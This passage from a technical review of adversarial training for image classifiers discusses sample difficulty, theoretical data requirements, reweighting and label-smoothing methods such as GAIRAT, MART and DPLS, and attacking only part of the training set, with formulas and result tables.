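Lee and colleagues use this version to derive their label-softening rule, which makes the probability on the correct label proportional to $\alpha$. The derivation doesn't quite support the rule. The quantity they minimize is linear in these probabilities, each of which must lie between 0.5 and 1, so it reaches its minimum at the ends of that range. The best choice is therefore a sharp cut-off, with full labels for samples whose robust feature is stronger than their memorization feature and 50/50 labels for the rest. In a two-class problem, a 50/50 label carries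 no information about the class, so assigning one amounts to removing the sample. Proportional softening may still work better in practice, but for other reasons.

### The same support vectors with and without an attack

Liu and colleagues study a linear classifier under an ℓ2 attack and get a result that is more surprising than the one they emphasize. Suppose a straight boundary can separate the two classes in the training data, even under attack. Logistic regression that runs long enough then converges to the direction with the largest margin. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training sample:

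$$M(u) = \min_i \; y_i\, u\cdot x_i$$

Standard training picks the $u$ that maximizes $M(u)$. The worst ℓ2 attack moves every sample a distance ε straight towards the boundary, so adversarial training picks the $u$ that maximizes $M(u)-\varepsilon$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which $u$ is best, so both kinds of training produce the same boundary.

That boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the samples nearest to it and so the hardest. Removing any other sample changes neither model. In this setting, the same samples matter for robust and standard accuracy.

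The choice of norm matters here. An ℓ∞ attack, used in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For weight vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, this sum ranges from 1 to $\sqrt d$, so adversarial training may lead to a different direction.

To find out what hard data costs, Liu and colleagues suppose that the samples come from several groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data, and its two classes are centred at distances $r_k$ on either side of the true boundary, with unit noise in every direction. Groups with a small $r_k$ are hard. A model that trains on $n$ samples from group $l$ has expected robust error over all groups of

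$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(\varepsilon-r_k\,g(r_l)\big)$$

$g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one. It doesn't depend on ε, and it increases with $r_l$, so training on easier data gives a direction closer to the true one. The theorem requires many more dimensions than samples, which makes $g(r_l)$ roughly $r_l/\sqrt{r_l^2+d/n}$.

The formula also gives standard error when ε = 0, and easy data is still better in that case. Dong, Liu and Shang found the opposite for standard training on halves of CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because the theorem covers only scarce data. Sorscher and colleagues also found that easy samples are better when data is scarce.

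The gap in robust error between training on hard data and training on easy data can shrink as ε grows, although Liu and colleagues state that it always increases. Suppose a test group has average margin $a$ after training on hard data and $b$ after training on easy data, with $a<b$. The gap is then $\Phi(\varepsilon-a)-\Phi(\varepsilon-b)$, which grows while ε is closer to $a$ than to $b$, peaks at $(a+b)/2$, and then shrinks. This is the same midpoint as in the logistic example.

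As an example, take 100 training samples in 5,000 dimensions, a hard training group with $r=2$, an easy one with $r=6$, and a test group with $r=4$. The approximation gives margins of about 1.1 and 2.6, with a midpoint of 1.84.

| ε | Robust error, hard training data (%) | Robust error, easy training data (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 46.5 | 5.6 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 27.8 | 54.1 |
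| 3 | 97.2 | 66.0 | 31.2 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 92.1 | 7.7 |

The proof rules out the lower rows by assuming that ε is smaller than the average margin of every test group, on the grounds that the training data are separable. But with so many dimensions, noise alone is enough to separate the training data. In this example, both training sets stay separable up to an ε of about 7. The claim is safe for small budgets, but for large ones we should expect the gap to shrink. In Lee and colleagues' results, the gap between easy and hard CIFAR-10 images shrank as ε rose from 4/255 to 8/255.

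### A lower limit on sensitivity for nonlinear models

For neural networks, Liu and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If this constant is small, a small attack can't change the output much.

The argument starts from labels that the input doesn't fully determine. If two nearly identical images have different labels, a model can fit both only by changing its output sharply between them. The theorem measures the difficulty of a group of samples by $v$, the variance of the label given the input. Let $C$ be the mean squared error on the attacked training samples and $h$ the smallest amount by which an attack can shift the output of any model that fits this well. Define

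$$\gamma = v + h^2 - C$$

When $\gamma$ is positive, the Lipschitz constant of a model with $p$ parameters, after training on $n$ samples of dimension $d$, is with high probability at least about

$$\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,p\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}$$

The constant $c$ describes how spread out the data is, $W$ limits the size of the parameter space, and $J$ limits how fast the output changes with the parameters. The bound rises with label noise and, through $h$, with the attack budget. It also rises as the training error falls, and it applies only when $C$ is small enough.

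For a mixture of groups, the bound is the largest of the groups' individual bounds. Early in training, only the easy groups have a small enough $C$ to be included. Later the hard groups are included too, and their bounds are the largest because their labels are noisier. This matches the timing of robust overfitting.

Numerically, though, the bound is very weak. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so $nd/p$ is about 2.8. Because outputs lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ can't exceed 2. Even if $c$ and the logarithm are both 1, the Lipschitz constant only has to exceed roughly 0.03. Any useful classifier would probably satisfy that, whether its training data was easy or hard.

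The theorem also equates difficulty with label noise. A picture of an unusual but unmistakable aeroplane would be hard for a network to learn, but its label variance is zero, so the theorem would not count it as hard.

Computing the true Lipschitz constant of a large network isn't feasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18s that they had adversarially trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The values are in units of 10,000:

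| Budget | Easiest images | Random images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 5.91 | 28.98 | 72.42 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.06 | 79.96 | 117.60 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.54 | 93.63 | 567.24 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.34 | 30.01 | 60.62 |
| ℓ2, 0.75 | 3.67 | 31.28 | 80.06 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 3.91 | 39.34 | 77.55 |

The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at 2/255 and 39 times at 8/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, the ratio stays around 20. During training on the whole dataset, the estimate started close to that for the easy images and ended close to that for the hard ones.

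These patterns are what we would expect from the theorem, but they can't confirm it. The estimates are upper bounds, so the true values could be low even where the estimates are high, and the estimates are millions of times larger than the theoretical minimum. Liu and colleagues ran the estimation 20 times and found very little spread, but that spread measures only the randomness of the estimation method, not how much the estimates would vary between separately trained networks.

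### How much data robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give the best-known result on how much data robustness requires, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They study two classes centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$ in $d$ dimensions, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and each coordinate has noise of standard deviation $s$, a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. One training sample is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but the number needed under an ℓ∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

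A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Multiply each training sample by its label and average the results to get the weights $w$.

1. The average of $n$ samples is $\theta$ plus noise of length about $s\sqrt{d/n}$.
2. On a typical clean test sample, the score is about $w\cdot\theta\approx d$. Even with $n=1$, the random part of the score is only about $s^2\sqrt d$, which is smaller than $d$.
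3. An attack changes every coordinate by ε in the worst direction. This lowers the score by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ times the length of $w$, or about $\varepsilon d\sqrt{1+s^2/n}$.
4. The score stays positive if $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+s^2/n}<1$. For small ε this means $n>\varepsilon^2s^2$, and $s^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$.

When a model is trained on few samples, its weights contain a lot of noise spread over all the coordinates. This noise mostly averages out on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit it in every coordinate at once. Doubling the attacker's perturbation budget quadruples the number of samples needed for robust accuracy.

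Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ samples, the expected robust error of any method is close to one half, the same as guessing. The requirement depends on the data. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, rounding the attacked input back to those values undoes a small attack, so robust learning needs no more data than standard learning. They also found that on SVHN, a real dataset, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

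However, more data doesn't always narrow the gap between robust and standard models' loss on clean test data. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study this gap for a linear classifier with a linear loss and a limit on each weight. Standard training gives every feature the maximum weight, with the same sign as the feature's average in the training data. Adversarial training does the same if the absolute value of that average is above ε, and otherwise drops the feature.

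Suppose a feature has a true average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can shift it by up to 1.5. The feature helps on clean inputs, but the attacker can reverse it. If the feature's average in a small training set happens to exceed 1.5, adversarial training keeps the feature with the correct sign. The chance of this is 40% with one sample, 31% with four, 16% with 16 and 2% with 64. More data therefore makes the model more likely to drop the feature, which raises its clean loss. Chen and colleagues prove that when the attack size ε is larger than every feature's true average, the gap in clean loss between adversarially trained and standard models grows with every added sample. When ε is smaller than every true average, the gap grows at first and then shrinks.

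In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) track how the robust model's loss on clean data changes with more training data in the same setting. With a weak attack, more data always lowers the loss. With an attack slightly weaker than the features, the loss falls, rises and falls again. With a stronger attack, it eventually only rises. These results don't show that extra data makes a model less robust, because dropping a feature that the attacker can reverse is the right decision for robustness.

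If one model can be both accurate and robust, more training data should close the gap in clean performance between standard and adversarial training. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed such a case in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. Most of the data lies on a straight line, but the robust solution is a staircase with a flat step around each point. With few samples, standard training produces a good line and adversarial training a bad staircase, but with many samples the staircase fits better. When they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy also narrowed.

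Adversarial training can even reduce robustness itself, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. In their model, one coordinate determines the class and all the others are noise. The attack changes only the informative coordinate, so it takes away signal and leaves the noise as it was. Moving the training samples closer together along the signal makes the largest-margin direction tilt towards the noise. (Under Liu and colleagues' ℓ2 attack it doesn't tilt, because that attack costs every direction the same.)

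For 50 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with unit noise, classes 12 apart and an attack of size 4.5, the formula from Clarysse and colleagues gives a robust error of about 2% after standard training and 31% after adversarial training. They also found that adversarial training increased robust error on small image datasets with visible attacks, such as black squares on CIFAR-10 pictures and motion blur on photographs of birds. With enough samples, adversarial training helped there too. The result is a reason for caution with small training sets, but it doesn't directly cover the small ℓ∞ attacks in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments.

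### Why some samples can do harm when data is short

All these results on dataset size assume that every new sample comes from the same distribution as the rest, so they describe the value of an average sample. A dataset can be too small and still contain samples that make the model worse.

We can see this by combining the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues with the groups of Liu and colleagues. Each sample contributes its signal $r_i$ in the true direction and the same amount of noise as any other sample. After averaging $N$ samples, how well the learned direction matches the true one depends on

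$$\frac{\big(\sum_i r_i\big)^2}{N}$$

If every sample has a signal of 1, this equals $N$, so more data always helps. But adding a few samples with a weaker signal helps only if that signal is more than half the current average. Otherwise, the noise they add outweighs the signal.

Suppose 40,000 samples have a signal of 1 and another 10,000 have a signal of 0.3. Training on all 50,000 gives $43{,}000^2/50{,}000 = 36{,}980$, so the model does worse than with the first 40,000 alone. Adding 10,000 more samples with a signal of 1 would improve the model. Robust accuracy would benefit more than standard accuracy from these samples because the attack reduces the margin.

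The threshold of half the average doesn't depend on ε, so in this model the same samples harm both standard and robust accuracy. A sample can help one and harm the other only if the data has at least two kinds of feature that an attack affects differently, as in the model of Lee and colleagues.

The harm also comes from giving all samples equal weight. If each sample is weighted in proportion to its signal, the quantity above becomes $\sum_i r_i^2$, which can't decrease when samples are added. In the example it is 40,900, so the 10,000 weak samples contribute about as much as 900 ordinary ones.

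## Giving samples more or less weight in the loss

Removing a sample is the same as giving it zero weight in the training loss. Researchers have also tried less drastic weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i\, L(\theta, x_i', y_i)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the perturbed version of image $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its weight. Some methods give more weight to the images whose predictions an attack can flip most easily, because the network is least robust on them. Others lower the weight of those images or make their labels or perturbations easier to fit.

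### More weight for vulnerable samples

MART, a variant of TRADES, comes from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They start from the observation that an adversarial example turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the concept doesn't apply to an image that the network already gets wrong. MART therefore treats such images differently. As Dong and colleagues write it, the loss for one image is

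$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + \mu\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label on the clean image and $\mu$ is a constant. The second term penalizes predictions that change under attack, as in TRADES. With a correct-label probability of 0.2, this penalty has eight times the weight that it has with a probability of 0.9.

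*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which weights the whole loss. The rationale is that network capacity may be scarce in adversarial training. Networks that easily fit all of CIFAR-10 in standard training failed to reach zero error on perturbed training images within 100 epochs, and much larger networks did only modestly better. If so, training should focus on the images near the decision boundary, because they determine its position, much as support vectors do in a linear classifier.

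GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps $\kappa$, out of a maximum of $K$, that the image survives before the network misclassifies it. The weight is

$$\omega = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ shifts the point at which the weight drops. With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$:

| Steps survived | Weight before rescaling |
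|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 10 (never misclassified) | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch. With these settings, the safest images have almost no effect on each update. If half a batch is safe and the attack quickly flips the other half, each flipped image gets about twice the average weight. An optional burn-in period gives every image equal weight early on, when distances from the boundary mean little.

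The capacity argument is questionable. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that a WideResNet can fit nearly all the perturbed CIFAR-10 training images if it trains for long enough, so the failure to do so in 100 epochs may be due more to short training than to limited capacity.

### GAIRAT and MART under stronger attacks

Under PGD, both methods seemed to work. Dong and colleagues then tested them on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of attacks, comparing each method with the one it modifies:

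| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 52.07 | 51.04 | 56.19 | 48.12 |
| GAIRAT | 59.51 | 59.33 | 41.98 | 32.34 |
| TRADES | 52.56 | 51.75 | 55.20 | 48.58 |
| MART | 53.81 | 53.39 | 52.76 | 46.57 |

GAIRAT's robust accuracy is 7 points higher than that of plain PGD training under ten-step PGD, but 16 points lower under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, should normally be weaker than PGD. It is much stronger than PGD against GAIRAT, which indicates that the network's gradients are a poor guide for PGD. MART shows a smaller reversal of the same kind, and it scores 2 points below TRADES under AutoAttack. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, Lee and colleagues also measured lower robust accuracy for MART (52.19%) than for TRADES (54.08%) under A³.

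MART may suffer less partly because its extra weight applies only to the penalty for changed predictions. For a misclassified image, this penalty is low if the prediction stays the same under attack, even though it is wrong. GAIRAT instead puts its extra weight on fitting the true label.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found a simple attack that exposes the problem. A network's raw class scores, called logits, go through a softmax function to become probabilities. They multiplied the logits by 10 before this step while running PGD. The scaling can't change which class the network predicts, but it does change the direction of the attack. They compared the results with those in the original papers, all for CIFAR-10:

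| Training | 20-step PGD, original paper | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

Scaling makes the attack weaker against the plain network and 10 points stronger against GAIRAT. In the public review discussion of GAIRAT, its developers pointed out that 200 small PGD steps barely lowered its accuracy, but extra steps don't help an attack much if they follow the wrong direction.

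Hitaj and colleagues think that scaling restores gradients that had become too weak. This is doubtful, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so weakness matters only when the gradient rounds to zero, and multiplying the logits would make that more likely. The formula for the gradient suggests another explanation. With $z_j$ as the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ as its probability,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j \big(p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_j$$

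PGD therefore pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its probability, although raising one is enough to fool the network. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.30, its closest rival has 0.25, and the other eight classes share the rest equally. The rival gets only 36% of the upward push, but it gets over 99.9% if the logits are multiplied by 10. Scaling the logits should therefore help the attack most against networks that give the classes similar probabilities. GAIRAT probably produces such networks because it almost stops training on an image once it is safe.

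When Lin and colleagues removed small-loss images, robust accuracy similarly rose under PGD but fell under AutoAttack. GAIRAT does almost the same thing by giving such images little weight.

The evidence against GAIRAT is strongest for networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Hitaj and colleagues note that the original model, which also trained on additional images with machine-generated labels, had 59% accuracy under AutoAttack. But extra data raises robustness by itself, so this figure doesn't show that weighting the samples helped.

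Later work tried to improve the distance measure. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) argues that the number of steps depends heavily on the path PGD takes. The step count is also coarse, with only 11 possible values when $K = 10$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a difference between two class probabilities, which varies continuously. This difference is a better measure of closeness to the boundary, but the method still assumes that the closest images deserve the most weight.

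### Easier perturbations and labels for hard samples

Attacking a hard image less strongly makes it easier to fit. According to *MMA Training* (2018), a single perturbation budget for the whole dataset is probably suboptimal because some images are more ambiguous than others. MMA sets each image's budget to its estimated distance from the decision boundary. It trains on misclassified images without attacking them, which is the opposite of how MART treats them.

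Instance-adaptive training, which Balaji and colleagues proposed in 2019, also gives each image its own budget and adjusts it during training. Liu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and compared the budgets with their difficulty ranking. Hard images got smaller budgets, with a correlation of 0.884 between the two measures, even though the method has no explicit rule about difficulty.

Self-adaptive training (Huang and colleagues, 2020) replaces each image's label with a running average of the network's own predictions, and also weights each image in the loss. Liu and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of the images had much smaller weights than the easiest tenth. On hard images, the network's predictions matched the adaptive labels much more often than the true labels.

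Liu and colleagues then tested simpler versions of both ideas. Their reweighting rule weights each image by $p$, the probability of the correct label on the perturbed image, and rescales the weights within each batch. The gradient of the unweighted cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-p$, so it is 19 times as large for an image at $p = 0.05$ as for one at $p = 0.95$. Weighting changes this size to $p(1-p)$ before rescaling, which is equal for those two images and largest at $p = 0.5$. The rule therefore emphasizes images of medium difficulty.

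Their adaptive target mixes the true label $y$ with a running average $\tilde t$ of the network's predictions $p(x')$ on the perturbed image:

$$\tilde t \leftarrow \rho\,\tilde t + (1-\rho)\,p(x'), \qquad t = \beta y + (1-\beta)\,\tilde t$$

They applied both methods to a fast form of adversarial training that saves computation by reusing each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. With a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.48% for the original method, 46.15% with reweighting and 51.17% with adaptive targets. The best competing fast method reached 51.12% but took about four times as long to train.

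They also fine-tuned an already robust WideResNet-34 on additional data. After five epochs, ordinary adversarial training reached 55.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Reweighting raised this to 56.41%. A TRADES-style penalty, which uses the clean prediction as an easier target, raised it to 56.55%, and both together gave 56.99%. On SVHN, the corresponding figures were 72.18%, 72.72%, 73.17% and 73.35%. The penalty applies to every image, so the smaller gain from reweighting alone is better evidence of which images matter.

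The reweighting rule failed in ordinary PGD training. When Lee and colleagues ran the published code on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 86.75% to 25.91% and robust accuracy under A³ fell from 51.81% to 21.93%. Adaptive targets raised robust accuracy to 52.87%. The failure may come from a feedback loop in which the classes the network learns first get more weight, which keeps it from learning the others. A network that learned only three of the ten classes could score at most 30%. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't yet account for why the same rule worked in fast training.

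### Difficulty-proportional label smoothing

Lee and colleagues soften labels according to difficulty, in a method called difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). It has four steps:

1. Train normally for 90 epochs, stopping just before the learning-rate cut, and count how often the network misclassifies each clean training image.
2. Rescale the counts so that the easiest image has difficulty $s = 0$ and the hardest $s = 1$.
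3. Give the correct class a label probability of $1 - (1-q)s$, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

The constant $q$ is the label probability of the correct class for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.5, so each of the other nine classes has a probability of about 0.056. The easiest image keeps its original label. The average label probability for the correct class is about 0.9.

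As a control, they applied ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label equally, with about the same average amount. The table shows robust accuracy under A³:

| Dataset and budget | Training | Original labels | Hardest 10% removed | All labels softened equally | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| | TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
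| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| | TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | PGD | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| | TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
| STL-10, 8/255 | PGD | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
| | TRADES | 33.16 | 34.91 | 33.99 | 36.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | PGD | 71.96 | 72.64 | 71.55 | 74.01 |
| | TRADES | 73.50 | 73.32 | 73.67 | 74.47 |
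| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 83.04 | 82.70 | 83.13 | 84.51 |
| | TRADES | 84.29 | 83.69 | 83.96 | 84.79 |

DPLS has the highest robust accuracy in every row. Equal softening has little effect except in PGD training on SVHN, so the benefit comes mostly from choosing which images' labels to soften. DPLS also lowers standard accuracy only slightly, if at all. At 8/255, the change ranges from a loss of 0.8 points on STL-10 to a gain of 2.5 points on CIFAR-100.

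DPLS still helps at a perturbation size of 2/255, where removing the hardest tenth of the images lowers robustness. In 2021, Dong and colleagues knew of no method that reliably gained robustness by learning hard samples properly without a larger network. DPLS may be such a method, but its gains don't prove that the network learns anything about robustness from the hardest images. With $q = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, the hardest image's label gives all ten classes the same probability, so it carries no information. Robust accuracy was still 53.92% with PGD training and 55.38% with TRADES, close to or above the results at $q = 0.5$. The benefit over removal could come from images of medium difficulty, which keep most of their label information.

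Lee and colleagues also used the same difficulty scores to lower the weights of hard images without changing their labels. This test bears most directly on weighting:

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, standard | PGD, robust (A³) | TRADES, standard | TRADES, robust (A³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Lower weights for hard images | 86.10 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 54.88 |
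| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

Lower weights raise robust accuracy by 0.8 to 1.4 points but reduce standard accuracy by about a point. Softer labels avoid most of that drop, perhaps because the network can learn from a hard image without having to predict its label with high confidence.

The exact timing matters little. Difficulty scores from only the first 10 epochs gave 53.34% with PGD training. Scores from 90 epochs gave 53.69% when applied to a new network from the start, compared with 54.03% when softening began at epoch 90. So a large network doesn't seem to need full labels for the hard images early in training, although removing those images early could have a different effect.

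Softening labels can also make PGD overestimate robustness. On SVHN with PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy under PGD by 24 points, from 52.88% to 76.53%, but by only 7 points under A³. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap looks like gradient masking. The 7-point gain under the stronger attack suggests that part of the improvement is real.

### What a change in weight shows about importance

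Measuring a sample's importance means removing it, which cuts its weight from 1 to 0, and a smaller cut may not predict the effect of removal. In the linear classifier that Liu and colleagues studied, any fixed positive weights lead to the same maximum-margin boundary, because the margin depends only on where the samples are. Cutting a support vector's weight from 1 to 0.01 therefore doesn't change the final boundary, but cutting it to 0 can. Deep networks that stop training early are more sensitive to weights, but the example shows that a sample can be important even if reducing its weight has no effect.

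GAIRAT's rescaling raises the weights of vulnerable images and lowers those of safe ones in the same step, so we can't tell which change caused its poor result under AutoAttack. Lowering the weights of safe images probably explains at least part of it, since removing the 10,000 easiest images from CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

A reweighting experiment is more informative when it has a control that spreads the same total change over different samples. Equal label smoothing is that control for DPLS, and the comparison shows that it matters which images get the softer labels. But the result concerns groups of images under one training method, so it is weak evidence about any single image.

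### Separate weights for accuracy and robustness

The TRADES loss has separate terms for standard accuracy and robustness, so an image can count more for one and less for the other, which a single weight per image doesn't allow. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this separation to study which images matter for each term.

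They rank images by "robustness confidence", a running average of the probability that the network gives to the correct label under attack. They call images with low values, in practice the hard ones, accuracy-crucial, and images with high values, the easy ones, robustness-crucial. The names come partly from results on test images, where training methods differed mainly in standard accuracy on hard images and robust accuracy on easy ones. That evidence is weak because there was little room for other differences. All the methods had roughly 15% robust accuracy on the hard images and 95% or more standard accuracy on the easy ones.

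Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which normally gives the clean loss a weight of 1 and the robustness penalty a weight of 6. From the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50, they changed one of these weights at a time for either the hardest or the easiest 30% of training images.

| Change | Hardest 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|
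| More weight on the clean loss (1.5) | Higher standard accuracy, severe robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Less weight on the clean loss (0.5) | Less robust overfitting, much lower standard accuracy | Little effect |
| Less weight on the penalty (4 for hard, 1 for easy) | Better trade: more standard accuracy gained for less robustness lost | Worse trade |
| More weight on the penalty (8 for hard, 18 for easy) | Worse trade | Better trade: more robustness gained for less standard accuracy lost |

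Standard accuracy depends strongly on the clean loss of hard images, while robustness training is best added on easy ones. This agrees with the removal experiments and adds that a hard image can remain useful for standard accuracy if the network doesn't have to be as robust on it. However, Ge and colleagues changed the penalty much more for easy images in order to produce effects of similar size, so the same change in weight affects the network more when applied to hard images.

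Their method raises the penalty weight in equal steps from the hardest image to the easiest, for example from 1 to 20. This is nearly the reverse of GAIRAT, which almost ignores the easiest images. Under 20-step PGD attacks, their method improved TRADES's trade-off between standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and raising the weight on the easiest images further reduced robust overfitting.

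The AutoAttack results come from one-step adversarial training, where they varied the size of the attack step instead, giving the hardest images the smallest steps. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of GradAlign, a one-step method, from 38.41% to 40.58% and its standard accuracy from 75.96% to 76.50%. For FastAT, a simpler method, standard accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. The change also kept FastAT's robustness from suddenly collapsing to zero during training. A weaker attack on average could explain much of the FastAT result, but it is a less likely explanation for GradAlign, where both accuracies rose.

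### More variety in hard samples

*Fairness is essential for robustness* (Mou, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents FairAT, a method that finds hard images, meaning those with high cross-entropy loss, and uses data augmentation to make them more diverse. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports improvements of 2.13% in average robustness and 4.50% in worst-class robustness.

This need not contradict the results for GAIRAT, because variety and weight can have different effects. Giving an image more weight repeats the same training signal, which the network can fit by memorizing that image. Different versions of the image are harder to memorize separately, so the network tends to learn features they share, which are more likely to help on test images.

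The averaging classifier from the theoretical results makes the difference concrete. If sample $i$ has signal $r_i$, weight $\omega_i$ and independent noise of the same size as every other sample, the learned direction improves with

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \omega_i r_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

Suppose 40,000 samples have a signal of 1 and 10,000 harder ones have a signal of 0.6:

| Training data | Value |
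|---|---|
| All samples with equal weight | 42,320 |
| Hard samples with double weight | 33,800 |
| 10,000 new hard samples added | 45,067 |

Doubling a sample's weight doubles its noise along with its signal, while the noise in new samples partly cancels out. An augmented copy falls in between because it shares some of its noise with the original. In this example, adding one copy of each hard sample helps only if the correlation between the two versions' noise is below about 0.19. As before, even new hard samples do harm if their signal is too weak.

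Average robustness can improve without neglecting the harder classes. FairAT augments hard images, which should shift training towards the harder classes, and average robustness still rose. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points on the five harder classes and by 1.0 point on the five easier ones.

Data augmentation can improve robustness no matter which images are augmented, so FairAT's gain may not depend on choosing the hard ones. Applying the same augmentation to randomly chosen images would test this. Repeating the hard images unchanged, with the same number of extra updates, would separate the effect of giving them more weight from the effect of the variety that augmentation adds.

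## Attacking only some of the training samples

Adversarial training can also keep every sample at full weight but perturb only some of them. The rest stay in the training set as ordinary clean images, which makes it possible to split a sample's importance for robustness into two parts. For any group of samples, let $R_{\text{out}}$ be the robust accuracy of a model that trains without the group, $R_{\text{clean}}$ the robust accuracy when it trains on the group unperturbed, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ the robust accuracy when it trains on the group under attack. Then

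$$R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{out}} = \big(R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{out}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Removal experiments measure the left side. On the right, the first bracket is the group's value as clean data and the second is its value as adversarial examples. The two values can have opposite signs.

The practical reason to attack only some of the images is speed, because a PGD attack with $K$ steps needs about $K$ extra passes through the network for each image. Attacking a share $\rho$ of the images makes training faster by a factor of about $(K+1)/(\rho K+1)$ than attacking all of them. With ten steps and a quarter of the images, that factor is about 3.1.

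### Robustness in classes that are never attacked

The main study of this kind comes from Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. Before training, they split the training set into two fixed parts, A and B. The model trains on both, but only the images in A are attacked:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[w_A\,\mathbb{1}[x \in A]\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + w_B\,\mathbb{1}[x \in B]\,L(\theta, x, y)\Big]$$

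Both weights are normally 1. Most of the experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They use early stopping and test with AutoAttack.

They began by putting a single CIFAR-10 class in A. Without any adversarial training, robust accuracy is close to zero, but attacking one class made the other nine considerably more robust:

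| Attacked class | Robust accuracy on that class | Same class when all are attacked | Robust accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 94 | 85 | 17.1 |
| Truck | 92 | 81 | 21.9 |
| Horse | 89 | 79 | 27.3 |
| Bird | 80 | 53 | 34.3 |
| Dog | 61 | 53 | 34.9 |
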